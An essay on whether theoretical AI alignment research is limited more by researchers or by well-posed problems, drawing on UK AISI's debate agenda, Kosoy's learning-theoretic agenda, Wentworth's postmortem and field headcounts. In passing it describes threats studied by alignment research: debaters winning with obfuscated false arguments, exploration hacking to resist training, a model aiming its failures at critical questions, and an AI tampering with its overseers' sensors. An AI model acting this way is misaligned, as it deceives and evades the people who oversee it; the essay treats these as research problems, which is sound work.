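# Whether theoretical AI alignment is short of researchers or of open problems

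## What the claim says and how a bottleneck is recognised

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, including systems that may become more capable than the people who build them. Much of the work is experimental, with researchers training models, testing them and studying their internal workings. Theoretical alignment research, which instead uses mathematics, theoretical computer science and formal philosophy, is a small part of a field that is itself small. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* estimates that all alignment work so far, experiments included, amounts to a few thousand person-years, most of it in a handful of approaches. It is Edmund Lau's write-up of a talk that Geoffrey Irving gave in October 2025 as chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

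The claim is that theoretical alignment is short of researchers rather than open problems. On this view, theorists have already written down more questions that a trained person could start on than there are trained people to take them, and the quickest way to get more results is to recruit and train more theorists. UK AISI put the point most strongly in its alignment team's 2025 research agenda, which said that existing problems alone could support about ten times as many theorists. Others think the shortage is of good problems, or of experienced supervisors and money for salaries. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a problem and who counts as a researcher, since neither term is used precisely.

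### What the theorists work on

In an interview with Petillo, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment full time, gave the usual argument for doing theory alongside experiment, which is that a trend measured on today's systems may break later and nobody will see the break coming without a theory. She added a second reason in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). A proof that a design is aligned never justifies complete confidence, but it reduces the question to whether the proof's assumptions hold in the real machine. They may not, just as a provably secure protocol doesn't protect a user whose password is their birthday.

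Five strands of work come up repeatedly. Agent foundations is the attempt to describe agents mathematically: what it means for an algorithm to have goals and beliefs, which kinds of agent are possible, and what they can and cannot do. The learning-theoretic agenda is Kosoy's programme within agent foundations. *Agent Foundations*, a page from MATS, a large fellowship programme for new AI safety researchers, describes the agenda's tools as computational learning theory (the study of how much data and computing time learning takes) and algorithmic information theory (which measures how complex a thing is by the length of the shortest program that produces it). The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, works on formal explanations of neural networks. Shallow Review's *Theory* summarises the aim of this kind of work as making explanations of a network's behaviour mathematically exact,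 finding them automatically, and using them to predict which unfamiliar inputs will set off extreme behaviour.

The theory of scalable oversight is about how people and AI systems can supervise AI systems stronger than themselves. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives its aims as formal guarantees for such methods and proofs of their limits. The method that theorists discuss most is debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge under rules meant to make honest argument the winning strategy. Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings can give the same function. Alignment researchers hope to use it to relate the internal structure of a trained network to the data it was trained on.

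These strands require quite different training. A complexity theorist can start work on debate without knowing any algorithmic information theory, and someone who has spent years on reinforcement learning theory (the mathematics of learning by reward) is much better prepared for Kosoy's questions than for ARC's. One strand may therefore be short of people while another is short of problems, so a claim about "theorists" in general can hold for one strand but not the other.

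### Three grades of problem

Hilbert's *Mathematical Problems* (1902), the English text of a lecture he gave in Paris in 1900, lists 23 problems for the new century. They range from exact to very vague, so they include an example of each grade.

A formal conjecture is a mathematical statement precise enough that a proof or a counterexample would settle it. One example, from Hilbert's third problem, is that any polyhedron can be cut into finitely many polyhedral pieces and reassembled into any other polyhedron of equal volume. Max Dehn settled this conjecture in 1900 by showing that it is false.

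A machine can even check the proofs of statements of this grade. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic who had worked with its system Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, and a day later the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They also confirmed that the code stated the conjecture correctly, which still matters because a flawless proof of a wrongly transcribed conjecture would not settle the original.

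A semi-formal problem has a clear aim and setting, but someone must still choose some of the definitions. Hilbert's tenth problem was semi-formal when he posed it in 1900. He asked for a process that would determine, in a finite number of operations, whether a given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in integers, but nobody had yet defined "process". A positive answer would hardly have needed a definition, since a mathematician could have exhibited a process that worked. But the answer turned out to be no, and proving that no process works requires a definition that covers all possible processes. Logicians supplied one in the 1930s, about halfway through the 70 years it took to solve the problem. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson.

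A research direction is a topic that people think is promising but that has no agreed criterion for a solution. For example, Hilbert's last problem was to further develop the calculus of variations, the branch of mathematics concerned with finding the curve or function that maximises or minimises some quantity. Mathematicians have since developed it a great deal, but nobody can say whether the problem is solved.

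A problem is well specified, or ready, if it is a formal conjecture, or a semi-formal problem close enough to one that a newcomer with the right training could start on it. A precise problem can still be hard; the Riemann hypothesis was exact from the beginning and has remained unproved for 167 years. Hilbert wanted a good problem to be difficult enough to entice and yet "not completely inaccessible, lest it mock at our efforts". Published lists of open problems in alignment tend to mix ready problems with less specified ones, and UK AISI warned that many entries on its own list were not yet concrete enough to work on, so the length of such a list is a poor guide to how many people could work on it.

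### Three meanings of "researchers"

A recruiter who reports plenty of interest is usually counting applicants. A university department would more naturally count qualified people, who know the required mathematics and could learn from the literature. Neither count measures how many capable researchers there are, meaning people who can make original progress on a theoretical alignment problem with little supervision.

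Formal credentials do not identify the capable researchers either. A count of doctorates would have left out Kosoy, who told Petillo that she went into the software industry after a bachelor's degree in mathematics and worked on alignment in her free time until the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations in the field, offered to pay her.

A funding bid shows how much the three meanings can differ. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked donors to pay for a third member of her two-person research group for about a year. When the form asked about likely causes of failure, she answered first that the group might not find a suitable researcher, and second that it might hire one who proved insufficiently skilled. She also budgeted time to train the new member. An applicant, then, might not be suitable, and a person who looked suitable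 might still fall short at work, which is hard to predict from a CV. The bid raised no money, so neither risk was tested. It does show that money is a separate input, since the group had spent about 400,000 dollars in the previous year.

### A bottleneck and its marginal effect

A bottleneck is the input that would raise research output most if the field had one more unit of it. A field can therefore have far fewer researchers than its subject warrants and still gain nothing from adding another, if that person would have no problem to work on or nobody to learn from.

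A small model makes the reasoning explicit. Its numbers are an illustration and describe no real field. Let $P$ be the number of ready problems, $R$ the number of effective researchers (people who can carry a problem to its end, alone or with the supervision they have), and $f$ the number of problems each of them finishes in a year. The year's results are then

$$Y = \min(P,\; R \times f)$$

since nobody can solve more problems than exist, or more than the available people have time for. Take $f$ to be 0.5, so that a problem costs one person two years.

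| Case | Ready problems | Effective researchers | Results in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| Twice the problems | 120 | 20 | 10 |
| Twice the researchers | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Few ready problems | 8 | 20 | 8 |
| Few ready problems, twice the researchers | 8 | 40 | 8 |
| 20 newcomers, 4 mentors | 60 | 28 | 14 |

At the starting point, one more researcher adds half a result a year and one more problem adds nothing, so researchers are the bottleneck. With only 8 ready problems, one more ready problem adds a whole result and recruits add nothing, however good they are, so problems are the bottleneck.

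The last row adds supervision. Twenty newcomers arrive who cannot yet work alone. Four mentors can each support two of them, so only eight become effective, and the field produces 14 results a year instead of the 20 that a headcount of 40 would suggest. One more newcomer or one more problem would add nothing, but one more mentor would add one result a year. The field does need more people, as the untouched problems suggest, but it needs mentors rather than newcomers.

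By the same rough arithmetic, tenfold growth to 200 effective researchers would let the field finish 100 problems a year. If only 60 are ready, the field becomes short of problems rather than researchers at 120 people, a sixfold increase, and further hiring is wasted. Even 20 researchers would use up the 60 problems in six years, and 40 would do so in three, unless somebody keeps writing new ones. Whether problems are abundant therefore depends on how fast new ones appear as well as how many are ready today.

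Neither $P$ nor $R$ can be looked up, but each kind of shortage should have visible signs. If effective researchers are scarce, precise problems will get little attention for years, even though the few people who try them make progress. If ready problems are scarce, capable people will spend months looking for a question or crowd onto the same one. If mentors are scarce, promising people will fail to get into programmes, or will leave after a few months without guidance. These signs are easy to misread. A list of 60 open questions is consistent with the model's starting point, but equally consistent with a field that has 8 ready problems and 52 research directions. A problem may be neglected because everyone who looked at it thought it was hopeless or doubted that it mattered.

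### Where the model is too simple

Taking the minimum assumes that one input cannot substitute for another, but in practice some substitution is possible. A problem with fixed definitions and a reading list can be given to a less experienced person and takes less of a mentor's time, while a strong theorist can start from a research direction that a newcomer could not make progress on. Several inputs can therefore be somewhat scarce at once, and adding to any of them helps a little, so a funder needs to compare results per dollar rather than per person. Mentors are also researchers, and if each of the four gives up half of their own output to supervise, the yield in the last row falls from 14 to 13.

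The multiplication in the formula also assumes that the fortieth researcher finishes as many problems as the tenth. Nate Soares of MIRI has argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that extra people on the same programme help little. Kosoy replied in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that her programme has a variety of "shovel-ready problems" that people can work on in parallel. If Soares is right, $f$ falls as $R$ rises, and the third row of the table is too generous.

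The model's most serious flaw is that it ignores the new problems researchers create. Hilbert thought mathematics would never run out of problems, because each solution raises many new questions. Suppose that, in the case with 8 ready problems, a researcher can spend the year writing one new ready problem instead of doing half the work on an existing one, and that colleagues can use it at once. With 20 researchers, the best division of labour yields a little over 9 results. With 40, eight write problems and the other 32 solve all 16. Doubling the researchers now adds nearly seven results a year, whereas in the table it added none. But posing a good problem usually takes more experience than solving one, so this gain depends on having capable researchers, not merely qualified ones.

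Problems also come from outside the theory. Hilbert held that the oldest problems in every branch of mathematics grew out of experience, and that the outside world keeps forcing new ones on theorists. In alignment, this source probably gives some strands of research more problems than others, since Kosoy told Petillo that the people working on singular learning theory are in much closer contact with experiments than she or MIRI is.

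Results differ enormously in value, but the model gives them all equal weight. The theory of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secrets over an open line, rests on a few ideas. Lau's write-up of Irving's talk uses this example to argue that one new idea from another discipline could provide a similar basis for solving a whole class of alignment problems. Researchers can rarely tell beforehand which problem will lead to such an idea. Fermat's claim that certain equations have no whole-number solutions looked special and unimportant, as Hilbert remarked, but trying to prove it led Ernst Kummer to ideal numbers, on which much of modern number theory is built. UK AISI also worries that, because the most critical alignment problems are hard to identify, researchers choose elegant or tractable ones and neglect others that matter more to the safety of the whole system. If new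 recruits did the same, $Y$ would rise without progress on the neglected problems.

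## The case that researchers are scarce

In a May 2025 post about its new research agenda, UK AISI's alignment team wrote that the number of alignment theorists "could grow by an order of magnitude studying solely existing problems". The team bases this belief on a method for producing problems, which the post describes. According to the team, people can work on most of these problems in parallel, because progress on one does not depend on progress on another, and a newcomer can understand a problem without first learning the whole plan it comes from.

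### From an alignment proposal to a list of problems

The method starts with a proposal for aligning an AI system. The team writes a safety case sketch for the proposal. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run, and engineers write them in industries such as nuclear power. Nobody can yet write a complete one for a highly capable AI system, so a sketch outlines the argument and marks the steps that can't yet be supported. The team then tries to restate each gap as a well-defined problem in an existing discipline, such as theoretical computer science.

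The team's worked example is debate, and the main claim in its sketch is that training a system to win debates has made it honest. The team chose honesty partly because many routes to large-scale harm involve deception, and partly because honesty is easier to define precisely than most of what people want from an AI system. To support the claim, the team looks for asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process will meet a specification given enough resources, such as training time, network capacity and good human data.

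The argument has several gaps. One is that a dishonest debater can sometimes build a false argument with so many steps that nobody can find the faulty one, not even an opponent who knows the conclusion is wrong. Because of this obfuscated arguments problem, honesty is intractably harder than deception in some debate games. The team was developing new rules, called prover-estimator debate, to correct this. Another gap is that the proof gives a guarantee about the limit of training, which is of little use if training never gets near that limit. A capable model could keep training from getting there by never trying the behaviour that training would reinforce, which researchers call exploration hacking.

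Even a successful proof would leave some errors. Learning theory usually guarantees a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small number, and treats the failures as random. With ε at one in 10,000, a system that answers a million questions gets about 100 wrong. Most of those errors will probably do no harm if they are random, but an advanced model that can control where it fails could place all 100 on the questions that matter most.

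Human judges also make mistakes, and this gap shows how a research direction, "make debate robust to human error", can become a mathematical problem. In the discussion under the post, one of the team outlined a more precise version. It assumes that a computation consults people who are wrong on some unknown fraction ε of the queries, measured against a given distribution. The task is to find a debate protocol that detects whether some choice of those queries would change the final answer, and that reports uncertainty if so. A complexity theorist could work on this semi-formal problem without holding any view about AI risk. It still makes a big assumption about people, as the team member admitted, though a weaker one than assuming that their errors are unbiased.

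UK AISI's *Learning Theory* does the same translation for learning theorists. A model can do well on its training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) and still act unsafely elsewhere, perhaps because the inputs have shifted or an adversary has supplied a worst-case prompt. A learning theorist will recognise this as a question about generalisation. The last step is to find such people outside alignment and persuade them to take on a problem, and UK AISI offers grants to encourage this.

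The sketch also lets researchers work in parallel. One gap in the debate argument is the problem of eliciting bad contexts, which means finding inputs on which a model would misbehave. Once someone has stated this problem separately, specialists in the internal workings of networks can work on it without decoding the whole network. Meanwhile, debate theorists can assume that a solution exists and continue their own work.

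Some of the problems should be worth solving even if debate, the proposal they came from, fails. A reader who did not expect debate to work told the team that its subproblems would be broadly useful anyway, and the team agreed that it was important for some of the ideas to be independent of debate. The value of recruiting theorists therefore depends less on whether debate works.

### Kosoy's missing pieces

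Kosoy told Petillo that "the main bottleneck is just in having more people working on this theory". Petillo had asked what would bring theory and experiment closer together, and Kosoy answered that experimenters first need some theory to interact with. She already had some questions for experimenters and expected faster progress in theory to produce more. The interview probably dates from late 2023 or early 2024, since Kosoy mentioned the war in Israel and called her 2023 status post recent.

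She also gave a reason why people should matter more than other inputs. Physicists get stuck without data, but theorists can study algorithms without running anything, because algorithms are mathematical objects. On this view, another theorist needs no laboratory or large computing budget. The theorist still needs a salary and, at first, someone to learn from.

Her supply of problems comes from a process rather like UK AISI's, except that she starts from an ideal agent instead of a safety argument. The ideal is AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how the world works, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Kosoy's questions are about where this model fails:

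- No algorithm can compute AIXI, so the theory needs a set of hypotheses that is rich enough to describe the world and still allows efficient learning.
- AIXI assumes that the world outside is simpler than the agent, and this breaks down as soon as the world contains another agent that can simulate it. Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents in worlds too complex for them to describe fully, addresses this failure.
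- Its notion of simplicity gives the observer a privileged place in the universe.
- Its reward depends on what it observes, whereas people may want an AI system to care about things that it cannot observe directly.
- The theory should also say how much data an agent needs to learn a particular fact.

Several people could work through such a list at once, but a recruit first has to learn the one theory that all the questions belong to. By contrast, someone who takes on UK AISI's problem about human error can begin with ordinary complexity theory.

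While trying to recruit in February 2025, Kosoy (2025), in *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, again called her agenda's research directions "shovel-ready" and said they needed more researchers. The sample topics included string machines, compositional control theory and the learnability of decision rules for credal sets (sets of probability distributions, which can represent beliefs too vague for a single distribution). A typical participant would take an existing idea, write a more detailed or rigorous explanation than any that existed, and possibly prove some basic results needed for later work. So by "shovel-ready" she meant that a trained person could make an idea precise in about three months. Such a project is a semi-formal problem rather than a formal conjecture.

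Few people could have met Kosoy's requirements. Applicants needed a strong background in mathematics and research experience that included proving nontrivial original theorems. She did not insist on credentials, but the typical applicant she described was a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher in mathematics or computer science, and a strong one would have at least a preprint or something comparable. All applicants would also take a test with several mathematical problems. They had to be seriously interested in alignment and at least considering it as a long-term career. Most people who worry about AI have never proved an original theorem, and most of those who have are already building careers in other areas of mathematics.

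Kosoy planned to accept two to four people into the programme. In a comment on the post, she wrote that interest so far had been modest and asked people who had decided not to apply what had held them back. Interest may have been modest because there were few suitable people, or because suitable people preferred other agendas or had never heard of hers. One reader had put off deciding until after a course on learning theory, and another wanted to see the list of projects before spending time on an application. The programme never ran because she could not fund it, so nobody found out how many applicants would have passed the test.

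### The search for a transforming idea

*Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, published in May 2026, contains a different argument for recruitment. In a post the year before, UK AISI envisaged many theorists each helping to fill known gaps. Irving's talk was about rare ideas that transform a whole class of problems. He said such ideas had appeared repeatedly in theoretical computer science, and cited public-key cryptography and the PCP theorem. The PCP theorem gives a way to rewrite a mathematical proof so that a checker who reads only a few randomly chosen symbols will probably notice if the proof is wrong.

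Irving argued that a new angle may have a better chance of success in alignment than in a mature field, because the few thousand person-years spent so far have gone mostly into a handful of approaches. He suggested that complexity theorists, learning theorists, economists, physicists or cognitive scientists might see a structure in alignment that its current researchers miss. They might also discover that a whole class of promising approaches cannot work, which he also counted as progress.

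This is why he asked for fundamentally different approaches as well as more people. Suppose, for illustration, that each approach has a 1 per cent chance of containing a transforming idea, and that anyone who tries it will find the idea if it is there. Ten people trying ten unrelated approaches would have a nearly 10 per cent chance of finding at least one such idea, and a hundred people trying a hundred unrelated approaches would have a 63 per cent chance. If all hundred tried the same approach, their chance would be only 1 per cent. On this argument, a physicist with an unfamiliar method could be worth more than several additional debate theorists, although the debate theorists would be productive sooner.

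The history is weaker evidence than it looks, because Irving chose his examples from the successes. Complexity theorists have tried for more than half a century to settle whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. They have not succeeded, although the question is precise and famous and has attracted very able people. Nobody knows whether alignment is more like that question or more like cryptography just before the discovery of public keys. Irving accepted that all of the new bets might fail.

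### How many theorists there are

An order of magnitude more theorists could mean a hundred people or a thousand, depending on how many there are now. The most detailed figures come from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which covers the year to the end of November 2025. It counts staff in full-time equivalents, so two people who each work half-time on a subject count as one. The last column shows how many papers and posts *Shallow review* lists for each strand.

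| Strand | Subject | Full-time equivalents | Papers and posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Kosoy's theory of agents | 3 | 6 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Proofs about safety methods that have enough resources | 5–10 | 4 |
| Heuristic explanations | Formal explanations of neural networks, as at ARC | 1–10 | 5 |
| Natural abstractions | How minds form concepts, and whether those concepts match | 1–10 | 10 |
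| Tiling agents | Systems that modify themselves and keep their goals | 1–10 | 4 |
| High-actuation spaces | Descriptions of goals that do not depend on the type of computer | 1–10 | 7 |
| Behaviour alignment theory | Formal predictions of behaviour such as power-seeking | 1–10 | 10 |
| Other corrigibility | Systems that accept correction | 1–10 | 9 |
| Agent foundations, general | Agency, decision theory and related concepts | No estimate | 10 |

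The eight estimates add up to between 14 and 73 full-time equivalents. For comparison, the reviewers estimate more than 500 for iterative alignment, which means improving models by adjusting their outputs.

These figures are rough guesses. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information, and the project's *Methodology* does not explain how they arrived at the staff figures. A range of 1 to 10 probably means little more than "a few people". Some theorists appear under more than one heading, as John Wentworth does under natural abstractions and behaviour alignment theory, so the sum may count them twice. But it also leaves out debate and general agent foundations, for which the review gives no staff figures. The figure of 3 for the learning-theoretic agenda is probably the most reliable, since the group is tiny and Kosoy commented on the review. Other parts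 of the review did contain errors. A reader from AE Studio, whose work the review covers, complained that it listed three of the studio's papers under titles that did not exist.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety had about 620 full-time equivalents in September 2025. Its author found organisations using Google Search and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff from their websites. Three active organisations were labelled "agent foundations": Dovetail Research with 5 full-time equivalents, Kosoy's group CORAL with 2 and Orthogonal with 1. ARC, labelled as theoretical research, had 4. These 12 make up about 2 per cent of the total.

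Twelve is too low for theory as a whole, because the count doesn't separate the theorists at UK AISI or Google DeepMind from their colleagues and misses most academics. One commenter objected that it measured the number of people working at AI safety organisations, and the author agreed. Scott Aaronson, for example, is a university computer scientist who co-wrote a paper that Arb Research lists under heuristic explanations, but he would not appear in a count of ARC's staff. UK AISI wants to recruit people like him, so a count by organisation could miss much of the growth if the plan worked.

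In the same data, agent foundations shrank while the rest of the field grew. MIRI had about 10 people in this area until 2024, and without them the total at agent foundations organisations fell from 18 to 8. Kosoy told Petillo that MIRI had turned to outreach and policy because it thought there was too little time to develop the theory. She disagreed, since she expected several decades to pass before AI could threaten human existence. Her case for recruiting depends on that estimate, because a doctoral student who needs years to become productive would contribute much less if time is short.

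The author estimates that the field as a whole was growing by 21 per cent a year. If it grew at that rate to reach 620 people in 2025, the total comes to roughly 3,600 person-years, which fits Irving's "few thousand". At the same rate, theory would take about twelve years to grow tenfold, so getting the extra theorists sooner would require deliberate recruitment.

A low headcount is not by itself evidence that the field is short of researchers, since there would also be few theorists if there were hardly any good problems or jobs.

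### What the argument takes for granted

If there are now between 12 and 73 theorists, a tenfold increase would bring the number to between 120 and 730. They would need that many ready problems at once, unless several people can usefully share one. UK AISI did not say how many theorists it had in mind. Many entries on its list were not yet concrete, so the first people to hire may be the few who can supply the missing definitions, in which case a tenfold increase would have to wait.

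The problems must also be independent in a stronger sense than UK AISI's description guarantees. Debate theorists can work in parallel with specialists in network internals by assuming that somebody will solve the problem of eliciting bad contexts. If nobody does, the debate theorists' proofs will still be correct but will not support a claim that any real system is safe.

The argument requires suitable people to be scarce inside alignment but available outside it. This condition is easier to meet under UK AISI's plan, because a complexity theorist can solve one problem without changing fields. Kosoy was looking for a much smaller group, people who might change careers and who would first have to learn her theory. If UK AISI's approach succeeded, that would therefore be little evidence that she could fill her places.

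Finally, separate results have to add up to greater safety. A safety case needs every step of its argument. If a sketch has ten gaps and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of being closed, the chance of closing all ten is about 11 per cent. Whether closing nine would still be useful depends on what sort of problem alignment is. Irving described two possibilities. In "Basinland", training tends to pull a system towards good behaviour once it is close enough, so several partial solutions can together be enough. In "Adversaria", a capable system finds and exploits any remaining gap, and a partial solution may even do harm by creating false confidence. Irving said that nobody yet knows which of these describes alignment.

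## The case that well-posed problems are scarce

Critics of UK AISI's claim accept that theorists have written down many questions, but argue that answering most of them would do little for safety, because the hard part of theoretical alignment is finding the right question. On this view, important questions can be scarce even when there are many answerable ones.

Suppose only three of a field's 60 ready problems matter to safety, and nobody knows which three. More researchers would solve all 60 sooner, including the three that matter. But the field can't solve a fourth important problem, however many people it hires, until somebody poses one.

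Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had worked on the subject for about a decade, made an especially strong version of this objection in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025). He wrote that the field had failed to state its problems well, to state the important ones or to choose between them. "There's no list," he wrote, so a newcomer can't learn from the literature what the problems are. For example, he thinks the existing discussion of what values are is thin and is mostly about the wrong question. He also thinks the important problems tend to be illegible, meaning that outsiders can't easily see what the problem is or whether anyone is making progress on it, and so they attract less funding and fewer mentors and collaborators.

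In the discussion under his post, Benson-Tilsen compared alignment to reaching the Moon with the technology of ancient Greece. He likened most agent foundations research to mathematicians following their curiosity, who will eventually get to the calculus needed for trajectories, but only after a very long time. He believes a better way of working exists, though he doesn't know what it is and called his position "basically just a guess".

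### Pre-paradigmatic fields and deconfusion

Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic, meaning it has no agreed problems or methods. The term comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who used "paradigm" for what the members of a mature science share, including their standards for a good solution. Alex Altair (2023) wrote in *My research agenda in agent foundations* that without a paradigm, confusion is normal, and researchers don't yet understand even the basic objects they study.

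Getting out of this state is called deconfusion, which means replacing a vague notion with a usable definition. According to *Deconfusion*, a short online explainer, agent foundations researchers have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable and have certain provable properties, but they have not yet managed to define them. A famous precedent is the definition of a "process" that Hilbert's tenth problem required. Altair points out that almost everyone agrees this definition captured what people had meant.

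Altair's main example of a notion that still needs this treatment is optimisation. Informally, optimisation happens when something steers a system into a smaller region of its possible states. A powerful AI system would do this to the world around it. With a formal definition, researchers might be able to measure how much optimisation happens inside a trained network, or design a system that optimises only within a limited domain. Altair keeps a list of examples that a definition should classify correctly, including a ball rolling down a hill, a cap that keeps water in a bottle, a gas at thermal equilibrium and biological evolution.

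A few attempts show why this is difficult. One definition is that a system optimises if many different starting states lead to a few end states. The ball then qualifies, because it comes to rest at the bottom wherever it is released, but most people would hesitate to call that optimising. The answer also depends on how one describes the state. An isolated gas can settle into the same temperature and pressure from many different starting states, but if the description includes every molecule's position and speed, states that began differently stay different.

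Another definition compares the outcome with what would have happened without some part of the system. Without the bottle cap, the water could have ended up anywhere on the floor, so this test counts the cap as an optimiser even though it is passive. One could exclude both the cap and the ball by requiring an optimiser to have a model of the world and to choose its actions accordingly. But that would also exclude evolution, which produced eyes and wings without a model. It also requires a definition of "model", and what it means for an agent to have one is another of Altair's open questions.

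Altair expected even incremental results to take years. He hoped to have something he could write up as a paper by the end of his third year and a substantial body of results, possibly negative, after six. Kosoy was able to plan projects of about three months for her mentees because she had already settled many of the definitions in her theory. Someone who thinks those definitions are wrong will not be impressed by the number of such projects.

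### Wentworth's postmortem

In December 2024 John Wentworth, who works on the theory of how minds form concepts, published *The Field of AI Alignment*, a long complaint about which problems alignment researchers choose. He had hoped the field would progress much faster once it had a paradigm, but he now thought that hope was "basically dead" because a paradigm had begun to form around the wrong problems. He called what most researchers do streetlighting, after the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

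Wentworth did not argue for this premise but referred readers to his own earlier posts and one by Soares. Soares had gone through current research proposals to explain why he thought the field was neglecting a "hard bit" of the problem, the possibility that a system's capabilities suddenly generalise much further than its alignment. The postmortem is about why researchers would neglect such difficulties.

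Wentworth's main explanation is selection. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when that differs from what people can observe. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Funders can see whether Bob has produced something, but they can hardly measure whether it makes humanity safer. The field can therefore fill up with people like Bob without anyone being dishonest. Wentworth thinks a similar selection happens at AI companies, where a chief executive who wants to win the race to build powerful AI will prefer whichever theory of safety seems most compatible with racing.

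Bob's subject is debate, which is also UK AISI's worked example of how to generate problems. UK AISI would count some theorems about debate as closing gaps in its safety case sketch, but Wentworth might see them as more of Bob's small results. In the discussion under the postmortem, one researcher called Wentworth's verdict on the two topics massively overconfident. Theoretical objections about the worst case do not rule out every practical combination of methods, and nobody has proved that debate must fail.

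Wentworth's other explanation is psychological. A third newcomer, Carol, is studying the same problem as Alice when she notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors that people rely on to check it. She briefly wonders whether people could do without accurate sensors, sees no way to begin, and turns back to something easier. Afterwards, she may justify this by saying that she is making useful partial progress, or that her work will help with near-term AI systems, which will then solve the harder problems. This account is hard to test because Wentworth says that a person who flinches will always find another rationalisation, so he can treat any defence of an easier problem as further evidence of flinching.

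The supporting evidence in the comments is anecdotal. One person who had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety over two years said that the vast majority were doing tractable or comfortable things. Another commenter, a theorist whom MIRI had once supported, offered a different explanation, which was that many people concluded any work like MIRI's was doomed after MIRI in effect declared defeat. If that is why researchers avoid the hard problems, some of them may be able to do the work but have been discouraged from trying.

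### Whom he would recruit

Wentworth therefore wants people who can already see a way to start on a hard problem, because he thinks they will neither flinch from it nor drop out for lack of results. In his experience, physicists often can. He put the necessary ability and technical knowledge at roughly the level of a "physics postdoc", though he did not insist on the qualification and has only an undergraduate degree himself. When challenged, he explained that he was thinking less of raw intelligence than of the large amount of applied mathematics physicists know. This knowledge helps because people usually start on a problem by noticing that it resembles something they know and borrowing the tools that work there.

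He blamed the field's current mix of recruits on student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The clubs attract fairly typical science undergraduates, who he thought lacked the skill to see how to tackle the hard problems. He had tried training people and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He also wanted new recruits to have a largely separate community so that the rest of the field wouldn't draw them back to easier problems. His model was ILIAD, a theory conference where he thought most participants did see ways to tackle the hard problems.

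His account of recruitment was at least partly wrong. According to a reply from the perspective of MATS, only about 20 per cent of the fellows in its last four or so programmes had been undergraduates, and about half of those it accepted were working professionals. In its latest application round, student groups had supplied fewer applicants than each of five other sources, including personal recommendations, posts on X and online courses. So a large programme was not recruiting mainly from student clubs, though its fellows may still have lacked the knowledge of a physics postdoc.

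There is also little evidence that physicists make progress when given the core problems. One commenter asked whether anyone had checked this, and whether anything had come of ILIAD half a year later. Another doubted that a physicist's skills were the relevant ones, and said the work requires good judgement, originality and above all a willingness to remain confused for years, as Einstein did for about a decade before he had a publishable version of relativity.

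A more damaging objection is that theorists don't agree on which parts of alignment are hard. A commenter in the same discussion observed that the lists of core problems Wentworth relies on all differ, and that Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, once listed 27 disagreements with MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Most people's view of the problem must therefore be wrong. A researcher who refuses to be distracted by easier work may spend years on an irrelevant question, and the commenter guessed that such persistence had historically harmed alignment about as much as streetlighting.

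Leo Gao pointed out that the papers that mattered most for today's language models attracted little attention when they appeared, and that many academics dismissed the idea of simply making models larger. He argued that the study of networks' internal workings might be in the same position now. Wentworth largely agreed about that subject, and said it was plausibly on course to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as he expected. If researchers are this bad at recognising important work, a short list of the problems that matter could easily leave some out.

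### A rival claim or a stricter one

Wentworth wants to recruit people, so in one sense he agrees with those who say that theorists are scarce. But his standard is stricter, because he wants people who can see where to begin on a problem when others can't. In Carol's case, somebody would have to turn the research direction "do without accurate sensors" into a semi-formal problem with a setting and a criterion for success. Most qualified mathematicians have had much more practice at solving problems than at posing them.

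Wentworth and UK AISI could recruit the same physicist and still assign quite different work, because they disagree about which problems matter. If UK AISI recruited ten complexity theorists and they proved the theorems it asked for, UK AISI would regard this as progress. Wentworth would first want to know whether the theorems help with a difficulty that could make the whole effort fail, and he might say that the ten had only solved problems that were easier to work on.

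The two shortages can exist at once. The theorist whom MIRI had supported largely agreed with the postmortem and thought that most contributors should have at least doctoral-level knowledge. But she also had significant room in her own programme for strong mathematicians who are good at roughly concrete problems, even if they contribute little to the concepts. In such a programme, one person who poses good problems can keep several others busy. The field might then be short of solvers in the few places that have such a person and short of problems elsewhere.

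### New agendas or an agreed list

The year before the postmortem, *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations* (Nora Ammann, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Matt MacDermott, 2023) discussed how to strengthen the field, assuming that its work was worth doing. MacDermott thought that agency ought to have a good mathematical theory, and that people had spent so little time looking for one that the lack of success so far proved little. He wanted many people from different specialities to think about it, hoping that a small fraction would discover something fundamental.

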